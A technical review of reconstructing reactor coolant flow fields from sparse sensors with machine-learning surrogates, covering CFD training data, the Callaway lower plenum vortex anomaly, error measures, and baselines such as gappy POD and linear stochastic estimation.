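# Reconstructing missing flow data with machine-learning surrogates in nuclear and other safety-critical engineering

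## Estimating a whole flow from a few sensors

Flow reconstruction means estimating velocity, pressure or temperature throughout a moving fluid from measurements at a few points. Engineers call each of these quantities a field because it has a value at every point in a region. The problem comes up in aircraft testing, medicine and weather mapping. It matters in nuclear reactors because the coolant has to carry heat away from every fuel rod, but operators measure its flow in very few places inside the core. In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks on simulated flows to estimate the missing values.

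### What the simulations compute

The simulated flows come from computational fluid dynamics (CFD), the numerical solution of the equations of fluid motion on a mesh of cells. For a liquid whose density hardly changes, Min, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Exascale Simulations of Fusion and Fission Systems*, give the equations in a form without units:

∇·v = 0

∂v/∂t + (v·∇)v = −∇p + (1/Re) ∇²v

∂T/∂t + v·∇T = (1/(Re·Pr)) ∇²T + q

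Here v is velocity, p pressure, T temperature, t time and q the heat that radiation deposits in the material. The Reynolds number Re is flow speed times length divided by viscosity, and the Prandtl number Pr is the rate at which momentum spreads divided by the rate at which heat does. The top line means that as much fluid leaves any small volume as enters it. The middle line balances momentum, and the bottom line accounts for heat carried by the flow, spread by conduction and added by the source q. An engineer supplies the geometry, the inlet flow and the heating. The code turns the equations into arithmetic on the mesh and solves for every cell.

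Simulating turbulent flow takes a lot of computing. Min and colleagues put its range of scales at one micrometre to ten metres, and a mesh that covers this range needs a very large number of grid points. Simulations of a small reactor core with 37 fuel assemblies used up to 603 billion. Simulation campaigns that follow the turbulent eddies directly can last weeks. Most engineering work therefore averages out the eddies and replaces them with a simplified model, which takes much less computing but adds assumptions that are hard to check.

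Even the less demanding simulations add up when someone needs thousands of them. *Multifidelity Surrogate Modeling of Depressurized Loss of Forced Cooling* (Eaheart and Radaideh, 2026) uses faster models of an accident in gas-cooled reactors because running CFD for many combinations of conditions takes too much computation. Digital twins, computer models that run alongside an operating plant, face a stricter limit because they need answers in real time. *Neural Operator-Based Surrogate Model for CFD* (2026) says they cannot use CFD directly because of the computation it requires.

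A surrogate is a fast model trained to imitate a slower simulation from that simulation's output. In *Spatiotemporal Reconstruction of Global Radiation from Sparse Sensor Sequences*, Kobayashi, Tripura and colleagues (2025) measured the speedup on world maps of cosmic-radiation dose. Their network took about a millisecond per map, against 57.6 seconds for the physics code. Part of that gap is due to hardware, because the network ran in batches on a graphics processor and the code ran on a single processor thread. The network also requires a lot of computation before it can be used, because the slow simulation has to be run enough times to produce its training data.

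### Two kinds of surrogate

Many flow surrogates are forward surrogates, which take operating conditions as input and predict a field, as the simulation does. A typical one covers the coolant channel between four fuel rods in a pressurized-water reactor, the common type in which water under high pressure cools the core. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (2026) uses a dataset of 5,000 CFD cases for this channel. Each input gives the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heating at 100 heights along the rods, and each output gives axial velocity, temperature and turbulent energy at 1,733 points of a cross-section. On the same kind of task, *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) reports errors centred near 2.2% on unseen combinations of heating and inlet conditions. It describes the task as reconstruction,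 though the network receives no readings from the cross-section.

Reconstruction in the stricter sense starts from readings of the flow itself, and the operating conditions may be unknown. *FlowReconBench* (Tricard, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares fifteen methods, points out that the popular benchmarks for machine learning in fluid dynamics consist mostly of forward tasks, and that none includes reconstruction from scattered point sensors. A good score on one of those benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well a method reconstructs a flow.

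Suppose debris blocks part of the inlet to a fuel assembly. A forward surrogate with no input for blockage will still predict the unblocked flow, whatever the plant's thermometers read. A reconstruction may reflect the blockage if it changes a sensor's reading. But forward surrogates perform well when the inputs are known and similar to the training data. *Inpainting physics* (2026) compared one with a network that fills in the hidden part of a simulated blood flow from the visible part. Given only velocities at the inlet and outlet, the network could recover the full field, but the forward surrogate remained highly competitive on the kind of case it was trained for. The network had a clearer advantage when it received more of the flow or when the cases differed from the training data.

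Some plants combine the two ideas. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (2026) describes a research reactor with few sensors, where control-rod positions, power and bulk pool temperature set the conditions for a physics model. The model then computes the distribution of coolant flow without using any flow measurements.

### Why reactors lack flow readings

The most obvious obstacle is lack of space. According to the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a fuel assembly is a 17 by 17 array of 264 fuel rods, 24 guide tubes for control rods, and one instrument tube. Coolant water flows through the narrow gaps between them. The instrument is a neutron detector that travels inside a dry, sealed sleeve and never touches the coolant.

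Heat and radiation can damage sensors inside a nuclear reactor. *Constrained Sensing and Reliable State Estimation with Shallow Recurrent Decoders* (Riva, Introini and colleagues, 2025) notes that cost and physical access also limit where sensors can go, and that some quantities cannot be measured directly. It studies a small research reactor in Pavia, Italy, whose coolant thermometers have a stated uncertainty of 0.1 °C. Uncertainty about the exact position of the rods that hold the thermometers adds further error.

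In a large Westinghouse plant with four coolant loops, no instrument measures the flow through an individual fuel assembly. Each loop has pressure taps at a pipe bend, and the pressure difference across the bend gives the flow in that loop. The total is 135 million pounds an hour, about 17,000 kilograms a second, according to the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Manual*. At the top of the core, 65 thermocouples measure the temperature of the water leaving selected assemblies. *High-fidelity Modeling of Full-scale Pressurized Water Reactor Flow Fields* (Burnett, Kim and colleagues, 2026) simulates flow at the core inlet of a four-loop plant, assembly by assembly, to provide data for machine learning.

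A high outlet temperature can mean that an assembly is producing more power or receiving less water, because the heat it gives off equals the flow through it times the rise in the water's heat content per kilogram. The reading can also be wrong. According to the NRC manual, errors can come from the way streams mix around the thermocouple or from temperature drift at the junction box where its wires meet the copper wiring. Staff periodically correct the thermocouples against neutron measurements.

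Engineers have measured the flow through individual assemblies, but seldom under conditions that resemble operation. General Electric's *Core flow distribution in a modern boiling water reactor* describes a test at the Monticello plant in which a specially built device measured flow at the exit of selected fuel bundles, with cold water at atmospheric pressure and the lid off the reactor vessel. Flow varied by no more than 2.8% about the average, at 95% confidence. This result is reassuring about the design, but it applies to an unheated core with its pumps running symmetrically. Permanent flowmeters have a mixed record. Westinghouse's *Fuel Assembly Flow Rates PWR Core 1 Seed 2*, a test report on a pressurized-water reactor fitted with them, notes that some operated erratically.

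### Many fields fit the same readings

Nearly every reconstruction method starts from the same equation:

y = Hu + ε

The vector u lists the unknown field, with one number for each quantity at each point, and the vector y lists the readings. The sensor operator H is a table of weights with one row per reading and one column per unknown. The row for a sensor at a single point has a 1 in the column for the measured quantity at that point and zeros elsewhere, while the row for an instrument that measures a sum or an average has several non-zero weights. The last term, ε, is the noise in the readings.

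A case with three assemblies shows the difficulty. Call their flows u₁, u₂ and u₃, in kilograms per second. One flowmeter reads 70 for the first assembly, and the total through all three is known to be 240. Leaving noise aside,

H = [1 0 0; 1 1 1] and y = (70, 240),

where the semicolon separates the rows. The remaining two flows must add up to 170, and nothing more follows. Every field of the form (70, 85 + s, 85 − s) fits both numbers exactly. If water cannot run backwards, s lies between −85 and 85, so physics narrows the choice without ending it.

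An engineer has to make an assumption to get a single answer. If neighbouring assemblies receive similar flows, the natural estimate is (70, 85, 85). If past simulations always gave the third assembly 10 more than the second, the estimate is (70, 80, 90). Both estimates match the readings perfectly, so the readings can't show which is better. A flowmeter on the second assembly would resolve the ambiguity, but a second flowmeter on the first assembly would only reduce the noise in u₁. Errors in the readings also affect the estimates. If the true total is 243 rather than 240, the estimates for the two unmeasured flows will together be 3 too low.

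Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning here that the solution is not unique and that small errors in the readings can change it. Realistic cases have far fewer readings per unknown than the example. In the three-dimensional turbulence test of Tricard and colleagues, the field has four quantities at 1.95 million points, and sensors at 1% of the points measure two of the four, which gives one reading for every 200 unknowns.

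All methods therefore add a prior, an assumption about which fields are plausible, and they differ mainly in where it comes from. Interpolation assumes that values change gradually between sensors. Other methods assume that the field is a mixture of a few patterns found in earlier data. *Data-driven modeling for flow reconstruction from sparse temperature measurements* (2025) uses thermometer readings to infer velocity in a pool of water injected with steam. This is reasonable there because velocity and temperature had similar profiles in simulations. A neural network takes its prior from the fields in its training set. If the real flow resembles none of them, the network still returns a field, which may look ordinary.

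### Measuring the error

Suppose the true flows in the small example are (70, 80, 90) and the estimate is (70, 85, 85). The differences are 0, 5 and −5. Three common measures summarise them.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Relative L2 error | Root of the summed squared errors, divided by the root of the summed squared true values | √(0² + 5² + 5²) ÷ √(70² + 80² + 90²) = 7.07 ÷ 139.3 = 5.1% |
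| Root-mean-square error | Root of the average squared error, in the units of the field | √((0² + 5² + 5²) ÷ 3) = 4.1 kg/s |
| Maximum error | Largest error at any point | max(0, 5, 5) = 5 kg/s |

With three values the measures roughly agree, but on a large field they can differ greatly. If the true flow is 100 at each of 1,000 points and the estimate is exact except at one point, where it is wrong by 50, the relative L2 error is 1.6%, while the maximum error is half the local flow. Kobayashi and colleagues found a milder difference in their dose maps. The mean relative L2 error was 0.096%, but local errors reached 0.37% on one of the worse days, in bands that stayed in nearly the same places through the year.

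Relative error also depends on where the scale's zero lies. If a temperature field sits near 300 kelvin and the estimate is 3 kelvin off everywhere, the relative L2 error is 1%. If the temperatures differ from their average by only about 10 kelvin, the same error is 30% of the variation the estimate is meant to capture. Tricard and colleagues deal with this by rescaling each quantity with the average and spread of the training data, so that guessing the training average gives an error of 100%. Error percentages are not comparable between studies that scale their fields differently.

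### Error against the simulation and error against the plant

The true field in these formulas usually comes from another simulation. Researchers hold back some CFD cases, take readings from them at the sensor positions, reconstruct the rest of each field and compare it with the CFD result. This checks the whole field and measures how well the surrogate imitates CFD. Validation, which compares the reconstruction with measurements from the real plant, is possible only where instruments exist, and the measured error includes errors in the CFD itself.

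Riva and colleagues compared their network's reconstruction of the Pavia reactor with both a CFD model and measured coolant temperatures. The network's average relative error against the CFD model was below 4%. Against the measurements, its root-mean-square error was 1.52 kelvin, compared with 1.85 kelvin for the CFD model. A network that reproduced the CFD model perfectly would therefore have had an error of 0% in the first comparison and 1.85 kelvin in the second. Only temperature was measured, so the reconstructed velocities could be checked only against the simulation. The same is true of the flow through a single fuel assembly in a power reactor.

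## Simulating the training data for coolant entering a reactor core

Burnett and colleagues used their full-scale simulation of a four-loop pressurized-water reactor to calculate the assembly flows that plants do not measure. They hid some of these flows and trained a network to fill them in. The errors were largest in the bottom layer of the core, where the water enters and is most turbulent. Engineers have known since the 1980s that the flow into this layer can switch suddenly from one pattern to another, which reduces a plant's safety margin.

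### From the pumps to the fuel

In a four-loop plant, four pumps push water through pipes called cold legs into the side of the reactor vessel. The water flows down the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap between the vessel wall and the barrel around the core, and turns upward in the lower plenum, a bowl-shaped space at the bottom of the vessel. It then passes through holes in a plate, enters the fuel assemblies, heats up along the rods and leaves for the steam generators through the hot legs.

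The water reaches the plate unevenly, partly because the pumps leave it swirling, which Burnett and colleagues take into account. Garner, Dominicis and colleagues (1988) also point to the position of the inlets in *RCS Flow Anomaly Investigation Report*, a Westinghouse study of the reactor coolant system (RCS). The inlets of a four-loop vessel sit in pairs, and water comes down the downcomer fastest between the two inlets of a pair. This fast stream flows to the bottom of the bowl, while slower water turns upward just beneath the core. Together, the two streams make the water in the lower plenum rotate.

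The flow evens out as the water rises through the core. Fuel assemblies in a pressurized-water reactor have no walls around them, so water can move sideways from one to the next. Suppose one assembly receives 10% less water at the bottom than its neighbour. Friction rises roughly with the square of the flow, so the slower stream loses about 19% less pressure per metre (0.9² = 0.81). Both streams reach the top of the core at nearly the same pressure, so at any given height below the top, the pressure must be lower in the slower assembly. Water therefore moves into it from the neighbour, and the two flows become more alike with every metre. At the bottom of the core, this evening out has not yet happened, and the flow still has the pattern it had when it left the lower plenum.

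### Filling in hidden assembly flows

The inpainting data form a three-dimensional block of flow rates, arranged by assembly and height. Burnett and colleagues hid some of the values and trained a 3D convolutional network to restore them from the rest. This type of network works on small neighbourhoods of the block.

It makes sense that the errors are concentrated at the bottom. In the upper layers, an assembly's flow is close to that of its neighbours, so a network can estimate it well by blending their values. At the bottom, an eddy beneath one or two assemblies may leave little trace in the surrounding ones. More training or a larger network will not help much if the visible values contain no sign of the eddy.

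Using the method in a plant would also be difficult because the network needs some assembly flows as input. Someone would first have to infer these from thermocouples or neutron detectors, and errors in that step would carry over into the reconstruction. In *Inference of flow conditions from in-core detector measurements for accelerating SMR licensing*, Forget proposes to infer both the inlet flow and the bowing of the fuel assemblies directly from the detector signals. The project, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, uses BEAVRS as its test case. This public benchmark contains two fuel cycles of neutron measurements from an operating plant, but no measured assembly flows to check the results against.

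Burnett and colleagues also trained networks to forecast the flow over a short time. Unlike inpainting, forecasting uses the flow at earlier moments to predict what comes next. They compared an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that carries a memory from one time step to the next; a ConvLSTM, which also keeps track of which points are neighbours; and a DeepONet, which learns to turn one function into another. The ConvLSTM gave the best short-term predictions, probably because eddies drift from one assembly to the next, so it helps to know which assemblies are adjacent. This result does not show which network would be best at filling in hidden values.

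### The lower plenum flow anomaly

In November 1986, staff at the Callaway plant in Missouri were investigating alarms from the neutron detectors outside the reactor vessel. The plant was running at about 80% power. Recordings showed the signals jumping up or down by about 0.8% at random, every two to five minutes. When the signal dropped in one quarter of the core, the flow in the coolant loops also dropped, and a thermocouple above the core showed warmer water. The pumps' speed and electric current did not change.

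Callaway's owner and Westinghouse listed fourteen possible causes, and Garner and colleagues explain why they rejected thirteen. A loose object blocking the flow would have stayed in one place, but the disturbance moved between quarters of the core. Steam bubbles in the core would have depended on power, but the loop flow changed by the same amount at 30% power as at 100%. At Wolf Creek, a sister plant, the flow changed even at zero power. The remaining explanation was that vortices were forming and breaking up in the lower plenum, with each change taking one to three seconds.

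A vortex has low pressure at its centre, so less water enters the assemblies above it. The water in those assemblies gets hotter and less dense, which makes it worse at slowing neutrons down. Fewer neutrons then cause fission, which is why the detectors showed a drop. The vortex therefore affected the readings of several kinds of instrument, although none of them measured the flow into an assembly.

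Westinghouse found the anomaly at Callaway, Wolf Creek and both Catawba units. Indian Point 2 showed a much weaker form, and Westinghouse needed more data to confirm signs of it at South Texas. None of the two-loop or three-loop plants in the survey had it. Among the four-loop plants, the four affected units had instrument columns 76 mm thick in the lower plenum. No plant with 95 mm columns showed the anomaly, because the extra metal breaks up the rotation.

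Byron 2 had no vortices despite having the same slim columns and thin plates as the affected plants, so hardware alone doesn't explain them. Garner and colleagues attribute the difference to variation between the flows in the four loops. When the flows in opposite loops differed by less than 1%, as at Catawba 1, the vortices were stable and present 96% of the time. Callaway had a larger imbalance and had vortices 10% of the time, and Byron 2 had a larger imbalance still. If they are right, whether a reactor has a vortex depends on a difference in flow that its instruments can barely measure. However, the pattern is based on few plants, and they acknowledge that the uncertainty in the measured loop flows is significant.

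A vortex that never breaks up is harder to detect than one that comes and goes. It causes no jumps in the readings, and calibrating the neutron detectors removes the constant offset it produces. Its effect on the thermocouples is too small to stand out. Westinghouse proposed looking for it in neutron signal fluctuations below one cycle per second. At Callaway, the noisiest of the four detectors fluctuated about 1.8 times as much as the quietest when the most common vortex pattern was present, and 1.2 times as much when there was no vortex. A reconstruction that uses only averaged readings would lose this information.

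The anomaly matters for safety because an assembly that receives less water is closer to the point where cooling fails. The usual measure of this margin is the departure from nucleate boiling ratio (DNBR), the heat flux at which cooling of a fuel rod would fail divided by the actual heat flux. Engineers allow for the anomaly by subtracting a penalty from the calculated DNBR. If an analysis gives a DNBR of 1.40 and the penalty is 2%, the usable value is about 1.37. Garner and colleagues call the loss of margin slight, but the public version of their report leaves out the figures. Forget writes that the anomaly still leads to DNBR penalties at operating plants. Better knowledge of the inlet flow might show that a penalty is too large or too small.

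Westinghouse had to reconstruct the inlet flow itself to work out the penalty. Its engineers assumed a pattern of reduced flow at the bottom of the core, calculated the temperatures at the top and compared them with the thermocouple readings. At first they reduced the flow by the same amount across a group of assemblies. Later they took the pattern from a scale model of another reactor in which vortices had appeared. They also used the calculated warming to predict the change in the neutron signals, and found that it correlated with the measured change. The agreement supports the estimate but does not rule out other inlet patterns, because sideways mixing blurs the differences before the water reaches the thermocouples.

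### What the surrogate inherits from the simulation

Modern surrogates take their patterns from CFD instead of a scale model. If the CFD results show a vortex in the wrong place, a network trained on them will reproduce the error. The main sources of such errors are well known.

| Part of the simulation | Possible error in the training data | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Turbulence model | Vortices too weak, too strong or in the wrong place | Run several models and compare each with measurements |
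| Mesh | Small eddies and jets blur or disappear | Refine the mesh until the assembly flows stop changing |
| Boundary conditions | Wrong swirl, loop flows or core resistance | Compare with plant readings and vary each input within its uncertainty |
| Geometry | Missing columns or plates, straight fuel where the real fuel is bowed | Compare with drawings and inspections of the finished plant |

The turbulence model stands in for the eddies that most engineering simulations average out. The averaging splits each velocity component into an average Uᵢ and a fluctuation uᵢ. For a liquid of constant density ρ and viscosity ν, the averaged momentum equation is

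∂Uᵢ/∂t + ∂(UᵢUⱼ)/∂xⱼ = −(1/ρ) ∂P/∂xᵢ + ∂/∂xⱼ [ν(∂Uᵢ/∂xⱼ + ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ) − ⟨uᵢuⱼ⟩]

where P is the average pressure, the angle brackets mean an average, and a repeated index j means a sum over the three directions. The last term, the Reynolds stress, is the momentum that eddies carry from place to place. The equation does not determine it, so the engineer has to supply a formula. The common k-ε and k-ω models treat eddies as extra viscosity, which depends on how energetic the turbulence is and how quickly it dies away. Reynolds stress models solve additional equations for the stresses themselves.

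A steady calculation of the average flow cannot show a vortex forming and breaking up. Mo and Duan (2025), in *Turbulent Conformation and Flow Fluctuation Analysis in Reactor Lower Chambers*, simulated the flow over time, using a turbulence model that lets large eddies develop. They warn that slow pulses in a four-loop design might make the fuel assemblies oscillate, which could increase power fluctuations and wear the grids that hold the rods apart. They recommend monitoring for this during operation.

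*Validation and Application of CFD Methodology for Core Inlet Flow Distribution* (2025) shows how much simulation results can depend on the engineer's choices. The study simulated a one-fifth-scale model of the APR1000, a Korean pressurized-water reactor with 177 fuel assemblies. It used four turbulence models, three meshes and two commercial programs, ANSYS Fluent and ANSYS CFX. Earlier experiments on a one-fifth-scale model had measured the flow into each assembly. The table gives the spread of these flows, meaning their standard deviation divided by their average.

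| Source of the assembly flows | Spread |
|---|---|
| Measurement on the scale model | 5.7% |
| CFX, four turbulence models | 7.8% to 8.2% |
| Fluent, four turbulence models | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| Fluent, coarsest and finest mesh | 15.8% and 16.3% |

The predicted spread was almost three times the measured spread, even though it hardly changed when the mesh was refined, which is normally a good sign. The choice of turbulence model made a modest difference, and the more elaborate Reynolds stress model did no better than the simpler ones. By far the largest difference was between the two programs, which had the same geometry and flow conditions. They use different numerical schemes, but the study does not establish what caused the gap. An engineer using only Fluent could have changed the mesh and the turbulence model without learning that another program would halve the predicted spread.

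Boundary conditions include the core itself, because meshing every fuel rod would take too many cells. The APR1000 simulations replaced the assemblies with a porous block that resists the flow. For each direction i, the force per unit volume is

Sᵢ = −½ Kᵢ ρ |v| vᵢ

where v is the velocity and Kᵢ a resistance coefficient. The engineers made the sideways coefficient 24 times the upward one. This number controls how easily water crosses between assemblies, and therefore how quickly uneven flow evens out. An error in it would affect every layer of the training data above the inlet. Pressure drops measured along and across real fuel are the obvious check.

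The APR1000 study gave all four cold legs exactly the same flow. If Westinghouse's explanation of the anomaly is correct, equal flows are the condition most favourable to a steady vortex in a susceptible four-loop reactor. Training data generated only with equal flows might therefore include no cases in which the vortex breaks up. The training set for a four-loop plant should include loop flows that differ by amounts below and above 1%.

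Even correct loop flows may not determine the flow pattern at the core inlet. According to Forget, the order in which operators start the pumps affects the flow into the core, so two runs with identical final conditions could end up in different states. The geometry can also differ from the drawings. When the BEAVRS plant first started up, its fuel was new and its core symmetrical, but the power was clearly tilted to one side. The tilt met the regulator's requirements, and nobody has fully explained it. Forget suspects that uneven inlet flow bends the fuel assemblies, and a CFD model with perfectly straight fuel would miss that bending.

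### Comparing the core inlet with scale models

Burnett and colleagues had no full-scale measurements to check their simulation against. Designers usually measure the flow in a scale model, with a flowmeter in every dummy fuel assembly. This works because, once the flow is turbulent enough, each assembly's share of the water depends mainly on the vessel's shape and hardly on its size or the water's speed. The APR1000 model, for instance, ran at 60 °C and 0.2 megapascals, whereas the reactor is designed for about 296 °C and 15.5 megapascals.

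*Assessment of the three-dimensional flow field in the reactor pressure vessel* (2024) describes a test of this kind for China's Hualong One reactor. The test used a 1:4-scale model of the reactor's prototype, the CNP1000, with 177 dummy assemblies made of aluminium tubes. Of the 177 flowmeters, 151 worked. The engineers repeated the measurement five times and averaged the results. Flow ranged from 0.91 times the average in the corner assemblies to 1.07 times in the interior, with an uncertainty of about 0.5% from the meters.

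The CFD model of the test had about 20 million cells and used a k-ω turbulence model. Its error averaged 3.0%, with a standard deviation of 2.1% and a maximum of 9.1%. Since the meters were accurate to about 0.5%, most of the error must come from the simulation or from differences between the computer model and the test rig. The paper concludes that the simulation agrees reasonably well with the measurements.

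Predicting the average flow for every assembly would have given a maximum error of (1.00 − 0.91) ÷ 0.91 = 9.9%, in the corners. The CFD's maximum error of 9.1% is only a little better. The simulation did reproduce the general pattern across the core, which a uniform prediction cannot do, but the paper gives no baseline for judging the 3.0% average error.

*Validation and Application of CFD Methodology for Core Inlet Flow Distribution* also simulated the APR1000 at full size and compared the assembly flows with measurements from the one-fifth-scale test. The table shows the results for the study's top-rated turbulence model, with flows as fractions of the average. The last row is derived from the standard deviation of the measured flows, which equals the root-mean-square error of guessing the average for every assembly.

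| Estimate | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with the test |
|---|---|---|
| CFX | 0.064 | 0.62 |
| Fluent | 0.116 | 0.61 |
| Average flow in every assembly | 0.057 | None |

By this measure, predicting the average flow for every assembly is more accurate than either simulation. Both simulations get part of the flow pattern right but overstate the differences between assemblies. The published spread and correlation imply that shrinking CFX's deviations from the average to 44% of their size would reduce the error to about 0.045. Fluent overstated the differences more. Its lowest assembly flow was between 0.47 and 0.54 of the average, depending on the turbulence model, against 0.88 in the test. A surrogate trained on those runs would learn to predict about half the average flow for some assembly. These figures are hard to reconcile with the study's claim that its method is reliable.

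The two reactors also have opposite flow patterns, with the outer assemblies of the APR1000 receiving more water than the centre and the corners of the CNP1000 receiving the least. Both cores have 177 assemblies, so the number of assemblies does not determine the pattern. Changes to the lower plenum may also affect it. Hualong One has a different arrangement of parts there from the CNP1000, and its designers relied on CFD instead of repeating the test. The CFD predicted flows from 0.90 to 1.10 times the average.

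We can't learn much from either comparison about the vortices in Westinghouse plants. Hualong One has three loops, and the APR1000 has four cold legs but only two hot legs. Both simulations solved for a steady average flow, and the Hualong One team also averaged its measurements, which would smooth out any switching between patterns. For a closer test of Burnett and colleagues' work, engineers could build a scale model of the four-loop vessel, change the balance between the loops, and record the assembly flows over time.

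The Hualong One paper suggests using the measurements to adjust the coefficients of the turbulence model. This could make the training data more accurate, but engineers would then need to check the adjusted simulation against measurements they had not used to adjust it. The 151 working flowmeters could supply both sets of measurements if the engineers reserved some of the flowmeters for the check beforehand.

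If the four-loop simulation were as accurate as the one for the CNP1000, even perfect inpainting would leave an error of 3% on average and 9% in the worst assembly.

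## Setting a baseline with interpolation and linear methods

In the APR1000 comparison, guessing the average flow for every assembly came closer to the measurements than either CFD program did. Reconstruction networks also need to be compared with a baseline, a simple method that a network must outperform to be worth training. Tricard and colleagues point out that several recent studies test networks on the wake behind a single cylinder without any baseline, although simple methods handle that flow well. The usual baselines are interpolation between sensors, fitting patterns learned from earlier data, and linear regression from the sensor readings to the flow field.

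### Inverse-distance weighting

The crudest interpolation copies the nearest reading. Inverse-distance weighting averages several readings and gives the closer sensors more weight:

û(x) = Σᵢ wᵢyᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/dᵢᵖ

Here yᵢ is the reading of sensor i, dᵢ is its distance from the point x, and the exponent p sets how quickly a sensor's weight falls with distance. Tricard and colleagues use the eight nearest sensors and p = 1. Suppose a point lies 1 metre from a thermometer reading 300 kelvin and 3 metres from one reading 310 kelvin. With p = 1, the weights are 1 and 1/3, so the estimate is (300 + 310/3) ÷ (4/3) = 302.5 kelvin.

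The method needs no training data, but its estimates always lie between the lowest and highest readings, so it can't find a spot hotter than the highest reading. It also can't estimate velocity from temperature, and it doesn't account for walls unless distances are measured along paths that go around them.

### Gappy POD

Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD) writes a field as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns, called modes. Gappy POD fits these patterns to data with gaps:

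1. Subtract the average field ū from a set of simulated fields and put the results side by side as the columns of a matrix X.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition X = ΨSVᵀ. The columns of Ψ are the modes, in order of how much of the variance they account for.
3. Keep the first r modes as a matrix Φ, so that u ≈ ū + Φa, where the vector a holds the amplitudes of the modes.
4. Find the amplitudes that fit the readings best by least squares: â = (HΦ)†(y − Hū).
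5. Fill in the whole field: û = ū + Φâ.

H is the sensor operator, so HΦ contains the values of the modes at the sensors. The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares solution. The fit needs at least as many readings as modes. According to *Constrained optimization of sensor placement for nuclear digital twins* (Karnik, Abdo and colleagues, 2023), engineers usually keep enough modes to capture 90–99% of the variation.

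### Observability and the condition number

One example is a field with four points, an average of zero at each point, and two modes, (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. If the true amplitudes are 10 and 4, the field is (7, 3, 7, 3).

Sensors at points 1 and 2 read 7 and 3, which gives two equations:

(a₁ + a₂)/2 = 7

(a₁ − a₂)/2 = 3

Adding them gives a₁ = 10, subtracting them gives a₂ = 4, and the reconstruction is exact.

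Sensors at points 1 and 3 both read 7. Each reading gives the equation (a₁ + a₂)/2 = 7, so the amplitudes could be 10 and 4, 12 and 2, or any other pair that adds to 14. The pseudoinverse gives the pair with the smallest sum of squares, 7 and 7. The resulting field, (7, 0, 7, 0), matches both sensor readings exactly but is wrong by 3 at the other two points.

Observability is whether the sensors can tell the modes apart. The condition number measures how close they are to failing:

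κ = σ_max / σ_min

The singular values σ_max and σ_min are the largest and smallest factors by which HΦ scales a change in the amplitudes when converting it to sensor readings. If σ_min is tiny, some large change in the flow barely affects the readings. The condition number is 1, the best possible value, for sensors at points 1 and 2, and infinite for sensors at points 1 and 3.

If the sensor at point 3 is moved 2% of the way towards point 4, and the second mode varies linearly between the two points, the mode's value at the sensor is 0.48 instead of 0.5 and the condition number is about 98. The true readings are 7 and 6.92. Subtracting one equation from the other gives a₂ = 50(y₁ − y₂), so perfect readings still give the right amplitude, 4. But if the second sensor reads 0.1 too high, a₂ becomes −1 and a₁ becomes 15, and the estimate at points 2 and 4 is 8 instead of 3. With the sensor at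 point 2, the same error would have changed the estimates at both points by only 0.1.

Noise is not the only thing that a poor layout magnifies. Let e be the part of the true field that the modes leave out. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* derives the error of the reconstruction, which in the notation used here is

û − u = Φ(HΦ)†(He + ε) − e

The pseudoinverse multiplies both the noise ε and He, the sensor values of the part of the field that the modes leave out. *Subset selection for matrices by volume sampling* (2026) calls the size of the pseudoinverse the amplification factor. In the worst case it equals 1/σ_min, which is 1.4 for sensors at points 1 and 2 and about 99 for the sensor near point 3. The reconstruction can therefore be bad even with perfect instruments if the flow contains something the modes don't capture.

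An engineer can reduce the amplification by keeping fewer modes or adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large amplitudes. Both make the estimate steadier by pulling it towards the average field, but neither adds information about the flow.

### Linear stochastic estimation

Linear stochastic estimation skips the amplitudes and learns a direct rule from readings to field. If Y = HX holds the readings that the training fields would have produced, the rule is

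û = ū + W(y − Hū), with W = XYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is ridge regression. The penalty λ keeps the weights in W small, and I is the identity matrix. The engineer chooses λ by testing several values on fields left out of the fit. W must be recomputed whenever the sensors change. If the training fields include pressure, the rule can estimate pressure from velocity readings. Gappy POD can do the same with modes that cover both quantities.

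Linear stochastic estimation gives a different answer from gappy POD when the sensors can't separate the modes. In the earlier example with sensors at points 1 and 3, suppose that a₁ has a variance of 9 in the training fields and a₂, independently, a variance of 1. Both sensors read 1 above average, so a₁ + a₂ is 2 above average. Gappy POD splits this change equally between the modes and leaves points 2 and 4 at their average. Linear stochastic estimation with a small λ assigns nine-tenths of the change to a₁, because a₁ accounts for nine-tenths of the variance, and raises points 2 and 4 by (1.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.8. This estimate is more accurate on average for flows like those in the training set, but it is wrong for an unusual flow in which the second mode caused the change.

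*Latent attention on masked patches for flow reconstruction*, by Eze, Magri and Nóvoa, describes a more elaborate linear baseline. The method divides the field into square patches, compresses each one with POD and uses least squares to predict every patch from every other. It then averages the predictions, giving more weight to those expected to be accurate. Every step has an exact formula, so the result doesn't depend on a random starting point as a network's does. On a chaotic wake behind two cylinders, the error was 26% lower than that of gappy POD.

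### Two checks before training

Tricard and colleagues describe two calculations that use only the training fields and the sensor positions to predict how well the simple methods will do.

For interpolation, the question is how much the field changes between a point and its nearest sensor. The structure function S₂ measures this:

S₂(d) = ⟨[u(x + d) − u(x)]²⟩

ê = √(⟨S₂(d)⟩ / ⟨u²⟩)

Here u is the deviation from the average field, d is the separation between a point and its nearest sensor, the angle brackets mean an average, and ê is the predicted relative error of copying the nearest reading. If velocities typically differ by 0.2 metres per second across that separation and by 0.5 metres per second from their average, the predicted error is 40%. Inverse-distance weighting did better than copying by less than a fifth in the benchmark.

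The predicted error was within 1% of the measured error for two-dimensional turbulence and within 7% for the cylinder wake. It was 8–16% too low for three-dimensional turbulence, because velocity changed more sharply in the test region than in the training regions.

The decorrelation length is the separation at which S₂ equals ⟨u²⟩, and copying a reading from that far away is no better than guessing the average. Eddies at the bottom of a reactor core can be so small that interpolation would need a reading in almost every neighbouring assembly.

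The accuracy of gappy POD depends on whether a few observable modes hold most of the variance. To check this, the engineer fits the modes to fields left out of the training set, using every point, and calculates the remaining error. No other choice of amplitudes can give a lower error. The condition number of HΦ shows whether the amplitudes can be determined reliably from the sensor readings. The table gives both checks for the benchmark's flows.

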